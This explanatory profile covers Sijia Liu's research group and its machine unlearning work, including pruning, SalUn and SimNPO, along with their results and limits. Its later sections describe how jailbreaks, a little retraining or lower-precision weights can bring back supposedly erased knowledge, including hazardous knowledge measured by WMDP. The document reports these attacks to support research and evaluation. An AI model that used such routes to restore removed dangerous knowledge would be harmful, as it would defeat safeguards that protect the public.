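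Liu and colleagues also recommend checking whether a training failure comes from the zeroth-order method or the task. Researchers can run the same training with exact slopes along the random directions. If that succeeds where the zeroth-order version fails, the problem is probably the method. None of the ten recent papers they reviewed included this comparison.

### Workshops and tutorials

Liu founded the New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning workshops, which ran at the ICML and NeurIPS conferences between 2021 and 2024, according to Schmidt Sciences. Yihua Zhang was student chair of three of them. The tutorials in Liu's CV follow the group's research quite closely:

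- December 2022: robustness of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks (NeurIPS)
- February 2023: bi-level optimization (AAAI)
- June 2023: reverse-engineering deceptions (CVPR)
- February 2024: zeroth-order machine learning (AAAI)
- June 2024: unlearning in computer vision (CVPR)

Liu coauthored the textbook *Introduction to Foundation Models* (2024) and is vice chair of the IEEE Signal Processing Society's technical committee on machine learning.

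### Awards, grants and the move to unlearning

Early in 2023, the OPTML Group thanked Michigan State, the MIT-IBM lab, Cisco Research, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US defense research agency DARPA and DSO National Laboratories for funding. Cisco had supported the work on Fast-BAT. Liu's main awards and grants since moving to Michigan State are:

- **2022:** runner-up for best paper at the UAI conference, for distributed adversarial training
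- **2023:** a place in AAAI's New Faculty Highlights, for "General and Scalable Optimization for Robust AI"
- **2024:** an NSF CAREER award, for research on the foundations and applications of zeroth-order machine learning
- **2024:** an Amazon Research Award, for a project on machine unlearning and trustworthy generative AI
- **2024:** an award from the NAIRR Pilot, a US program that gives researchers access to computing and other AI resources
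- **2025:** Michigan State's Withrow Rising Scholar Award, for teaching, scholarship and service by junior faculty
- **2025:** the International Neural Network Society's Aharon Katzir Young Investigator Award for 2024, for his work on neural networks, which he received in Rome in July
- **2025:** an NSF grant for unlearning in large language models, with Stanford and Wayne State universities

Liu is the lead investigator on the last of these, a four-year project. Mroczek's *CSE researchers add $1.16 million in new research* lists $268,000 in funding for Liu's part. He also has an award from Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI program and a Red Cedar professorship at Michigan State University, but neither organization's profile of him gives a date.

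Judging by the grants, Liu's focus shifted toward unlearning around 2024, when he won funding for both that and zeroth-order optimization. The papers on unlearning started earlier, with the 2023 paper on sparsity and unlearning. Optimization research has continued, as the 2026 position paper shows, but unlearning is now more prominent. All six projects that the OPTML Group features on GitHub are about unlearning, as are four of the five papers Liu chose in April 2026 to represent his work on trustworthy machine learning. The fifth is the paper on fast adversarial training.

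## Machine unlearning: methods, tests and Liu's stated views

Suppose a company has to delete some of the photographs it used to train a model. Deleting the files doesn't change the model's weights, which still reflect the photographs. The surest remedy is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model from scratch on the remaining data. This takes a lot of computation and would have to be repeated for every later deletion request. Liu's group works on approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model so that it behaves like a retrained one.

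A model retrained without the forget set, the data whose influence unlearning is meant to remove, can still do well on that data. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) retrained an image classifier without a random 10% of its training images. It still classified about 95% of the removed images correctly, presumably because it had learned from many similar ones. An unlearned model that got them all wrong would be a poor match for the retrained model.

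Many unlearning methods solve a problem of this form:

minimize over the weights θ: loss on the forget set + λ × loss on the retain set

The retain set is data on which the model should keep performing well. The forget loss is low when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers. A larger λ better protects the model's other abilities.

The two losses conflict because they often depend on the same weights. In a made-up example with a single weight, let the forget loss be θ² and the retain loss (θ − 1)². With λ = 1, the best choice is θ = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. With λ = 4, the best choice is θ = 0.8, which lowers the retain loss to 0.04 but raises the forget loss to 0.64. If the two losses depended on different weights, both could reach zero. The group's first two methods limit how many weights take part in unlearning.

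### Pruning first

Jia and colleagues removed the smallest 95% of a network's weights and then applied existing unlearning methods. The simplest, fine-tuning, continues training on the data to be kept (the retain set) and relies on the network forgetting the rest.

In one test, the network had to forget a whole class of CIFAR-10 images. A retrained network misclassified all of them. Fine-tuning the full network raised the error on that class to only 22.5%, but with 95% of the weights removed, the error reached 73.6%. The researchers also measured accuracy on the retain set and on new images, and ran a membership test, which predicts whether an image was in the training data. Averaged over all four measures, removing the weights cut the gap to retraining from 25.8 points to 11.5. Fine-tuning took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 43 for retraining.

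Pruning helped less when the network had to forget a random 10% of the images, reducing the average gap for fine-tuning from 2.7 points to 1.9. Removing 95% of the weights also made a retrained network three points less accurate on new images. Iterative pruning, which usually gives the most accurate sparse networks, didn't help with unlearning because it relies heavily on the training data, including the images to forget.

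Jia and colleagues also analyzed gradient ascent, which updates the model by increasing its loss on the forget set. They proved that when this method removes a single example, an upper bound on the distance from the retrained model shrinks as the network gets sparser. The actual distance could change differently from the bound, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

A second version of the method unlearns and encourages sparsity at the same time, by adding a penalty on the total size of the weights. Liu had used a similar penalty at Syracuse to choose links between sensors. The unlearning method worked best when the penalty started strong and then weakened. The error on the forgotten images was then 5.35%, almost the same as the 5.41% for retraining, though accuracy on new images was 91.3% instead of 94.4%.

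### SalUn: choosing which weights to change

Some users don't want a sparse network, and it is hard to decide which weights an image generator can do without. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, kept all the weights but changed only some of them. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of a loss on the forget set for every weight of the original model.
2. Select the weights whose gradients are at least as large as the median, ignoring the sign. If the gradients are 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.05, the median size is 0.4, so SalUn selects the first two weights.
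3. Give the forget images random wrong labels and train the selected weights on them, while also training on the retain set.

The table gives the gap to retraining on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, averaged over the same four measures. "Sparsity penalty" is the second version of the group's earlier method.

| Method | Forgetting 10% | Forgetting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.78 | 6.79 |
| Random labels, all weights | 7.15 | 6.65 |
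| Sparsity penalty | 2.26 | 5.72 |
| SalUn | 1.15 | 2.65 |

Most of SalUn's advantage over ordinary random labeling came from the membership test. When 10% of the training data was to be forgotten, the test classed 12.9% of the forgotten images as unfamiliar to the retrained model. The share was 14.4% for SalUn and 37.4% for random labeling, which far overshot the retrained model's figure.

The 0.2% gap to exact unlearning given in the abstract matches just one of the four measures, the error on the forgotten images at 50%. In the same test, SalUn's accuracy on the retain set was 5.7 points below that of retraining. Fan and colleagues warn that a single measure can be misleading. Results for the same method can also vary between papers. On the same kind of network and task, fine-tuning had a gap of 2.7 points in the sparsity paper and 3.8 here, probably because the training settings differed.

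SalUn also worked on image generators. The team used it to make Stable Diffusion forget each of ten object classes in turn, and on average 99.8% of the images the model then produced for a forgotten class showed something else. An earlier method, Erased Stable Diffusion, did almost as well, at 99.4%. The team had no retrained model for comparison in this test because retraining Stable Diffusion would have taken too much computation.

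### SimNPO: unlearning in language models

Gradient ascent on a language model lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, but it has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO), an earlier method, slows it down by multiplying each example's gradient by a weight:

2p^β / (p^β + r^β)

Here p is the probability that the current model gives the unwanted answer, and r is the probability under the reference model, the model before unlearning. β controls how fast the weight falls. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when p is a tenth of r.

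Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argued that the comparison with the reference model causes two problems. All the weights start at 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent and damages the model's other abilities early on. The weight also depends only on the ratio of p to r. Suppose one answer starts with a probability of 0.8 and another with 0.01. When both have fallen to a tenth of their starting values, both have a weight of 0.18, even though the first answer, now at 0.08, is still eight times as likely as the second was at the start. NPO therefore suppresses answers the model barely knew too much and answers it had memorized well too little.

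Deleting r from the formula would make the weight constant, which is gradient ascent again. The team's method, SimNPO, uses this weight instead:

(1/n) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β)

The answer has n tokens (words or pieces of words), and q is the geometric mean of their probabilities. For one-token answers with β = 1, the well-memorized answer in the example starts with a weight of 0.89 and the other with 0.02. Dividing by n reduces the weight of long answers, which tend to be easier to unlearn. In one test, NPO had done worse on the shorter half of the answers.

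That test used TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. Researchers can add these authors to a model's training or leave them out, which makes retraining feasible. The main score is a p-value from a statistical comparison with the retrained model, and a value near 1 means no sign of a difference. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, SimNPO scored 0.99 and NPO 0.79. On a separate measure of the model's other abilities, they scored 0.58 and 0.57, compared with 0.62 before unlearning. NPO's p-value also gave no evidence of a difference from retraining, so SimNPO's improvement is less dramatic than it may look.

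Unlearning news articles was harder. The model's score on questions about the articles to forget was 62.9 before unlearning, 56.9 after NPO and 44.8 after SimNPO, compared with 33.3 for a retrained model. SimNPO also reduced the model's score on articles it was supposed to retain by more than a quarter.

Researchers still use SimNPO as a baseline. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) found that larger models forgot about as much as smaller ones after SimNPO but kept more of their other abilities. They also pointed out that such methods specify what should become less likely, but not what the model should do instead or when to stop. Their method stops automatically and achieved competitive results with much less computation.

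Fan and colleagues combined SimNPO with a retain loss, but *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective, so comparisons between papers need some care.

### What should a model forget?

When a model has to forget an image class, the target is fairly clear, but for a language model it often isn't. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had often left the target underspecified. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025. Liu's 13 coauthors included Stephen Casper of MIT, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, and Yang Liu of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and ByteDance.

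They first want researchers to define the scope of unlearning. A model that should forget Harry Potter may have learned about him from the novels, blog posts or news articles, so deleting the novels' influence might not be enough. They also want tests to include difficult cases within that scope, such as paraphrased questions, multi-step questions, and translations, since unlearning in English may not carry over to other languages. Tests should also cover closely related subjects outside the scope, such as econometrics when the model has to forget economics.

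Researchers also need to consider how a model should respond after unlearning. One earlier project replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball", which risks teaching the model to make things up instead of forgetting. Training the model to answer "I don't know" avoids this, but it could then refuse harmless questions too.

The second argument is that researchers should study data and model together, to learn both which data led to an unwanted output and which parts of the model produce it. Changing only those parts could reduce the computation unlearning needs and the damage it does to the model's other abilities. SalUn had applied this idea to images.

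Finally, Liu and colleagues want tests in which someone actively tries to recover the unlearned knowledge. They cite evidence that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and a little further training can bring it back. In one study, storing the weights at lower precision was enough for a model to reproduce copyrighted text again. Liu and colleagues are therefore skeptical of filters and special prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. They suggest training against an attacker during unlearning, an approach similar to the adversarial training that Liu's group had already tried to speed up.

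The paper is a review and an argument, so it doesn't show that following this advice would solve these problems. But it sets a stricter standard than the group's early image experiments, which mostly measured how closely an unlearned model matched a retrained one rather than whether someone could undo the unlearning.

### Liu's case for unlearning

In *Empowering Machine Unlearning through Model Sparsity* (2023), Liu gave compliance with data privacy rules as his example of the purpose of unlearning, though he also mentioned removing the effects of poisoned training data. By 2025, he was presenting unlearning mainly as a safety tool. He told Michigan State University that his group wanted to make AI systems "easier to 'debug'" when they are misused or produce unsafe results.

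In his later slides, *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Liu compares unlearning to surgery, which has to remove the bad part and leave the rest working. Alignment, as he describes it, shapes a model's responses without removing what produces them. It also relies on carefully chosen examples of good behavior, and poor ones can teach the model a misleading pattern, whereas unlearning can work from the unwanted material alone. But Liu sets unlearning the demanding condition that erased knowledge "cannot be easily reverse engineered".

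The slides also cover how his "algorithm-data-model tri-design" applies to unlearning. The algorithm determines how to unlearn, model analysis determines where, and the data determine what to use. The group's papers fit this scheme fairly well, with SalUn addressing where to unlearn and SimNPO addressing how.

Liu gave the opening talk, "LLM Unlearning: Opportunities and Limitations", at the ICML (2025) workshop on unlearning for generative AI. In their description of the field, the organizers warned that attacks "can recover ostensibly erased data".

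### Removed or only hidden?

Some of the evidence against unlearning comes from Liu's own group. At ECCV 2024, it reported that image generators could still easily produce unsafe images after unlearning, according to the paper's title in the OPTML Group's list. The title ends with "For Now", which suggests that the researchers thought the weakness could be fixed. The group followed this with a defense that uses adversarial training, presented at NeurIPS the same year.

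Relearning is a similar problem in language models. In an example from Liu's slides, a model that has unlearned several people's ID numbers gives out one of them after being trained on the numbers of two other people. Liu compares this to a boy who is supposed to take out the trash but hides it in his room. The house looks clean, but a dog can find the rest of the trash after smelling a small sample.

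When Fan and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a fifth of the TOFU forget set, SimNPO held up better than NPO, but its forgetting also weakened with more training. The group's main reply came in two ICML papers in 2025. One of them, which Liu summarizes in the slides, treats relearning as an opponent that can change the weights slightly:

minimize over θ: (the highest forget loss at θ + δ, for any small change δ) + λ × retain loss at θ

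The aim is to find weights where the forget loss stays low even if they move a little. Suppose two models both have a forget loss of zero, but changing the weights by δ raises it to 100δ² in the first and δ² in the second. If δ is 0.1, the losses are 1 and 0.01, so the second model's unlearning is nearly intact. According to Liu, this approach made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge and helped against jailbreaks.

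This is a sensible response to relearning, but the calculation covers only weight changes up to a chosen size, and someone with full access to the weights can keep training beyond that limit. The method should therefore make relearning harder, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

Vinith Suriyakumar, an outside researcher, asks in his *Bridgewater Talk* how anyone can be sure, without a guarantee, that a large model has unlearned a concept. The existing guarantees for one family of methods require a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, and there is usually no retrained model to check against. Liu and his coauthors had already called for certified unlearning in the "Rethinking" paper, and acknowledged that existing methods with guarantees generally work only for smaller models. In his slides, Liu still lists as an open question whether an unlearned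 model "truly" forgets.

It is also uncertain how much unlearning would help prevent misuse. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez, Fu and colleagues, including Casper, who had worked on the "Rethinking" paper, noted its promise for privacy and data removal but treated its use for safety as a set of open problems. One difficulty is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so removing one can damage the other. The usual tests are also indirect. WMDP, the benchmark in Liu's relearning example, consists of questions about hazardous subjects, and a low score doesn't show that a model would be useless to someone planning an attack.

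*A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) found no standard definition of what models should unlearn and no generally accepted way to evaluate it. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Du and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that recovery tests can still show that apparently successful unlearning has failed, although these tests can also produce false positives. They also found that general scores for a model's usefulness can hide damage to closely related knowledge.

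The ranking of methods depends on what researchers measure. Xu and colleagues describe one comparison in which SimNPO scored higher than RMU, a method that redirects a model's internal activations, on a combined measure of memorization, privacy and usefulness. RMU suppressed memorized material more strongly but left the model less useful. A developer worried mainly about dangerous knowledge might reasonably choose a different method from one handling a privacy request.

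Most of this research, including Liu's, changes the model itself, but AI agents also keep information in memories, search indexes and files. If a user asks an agent's developer to remove an address, the agent could still read it from an old conversation summary even if the developer completely removed it from the model.
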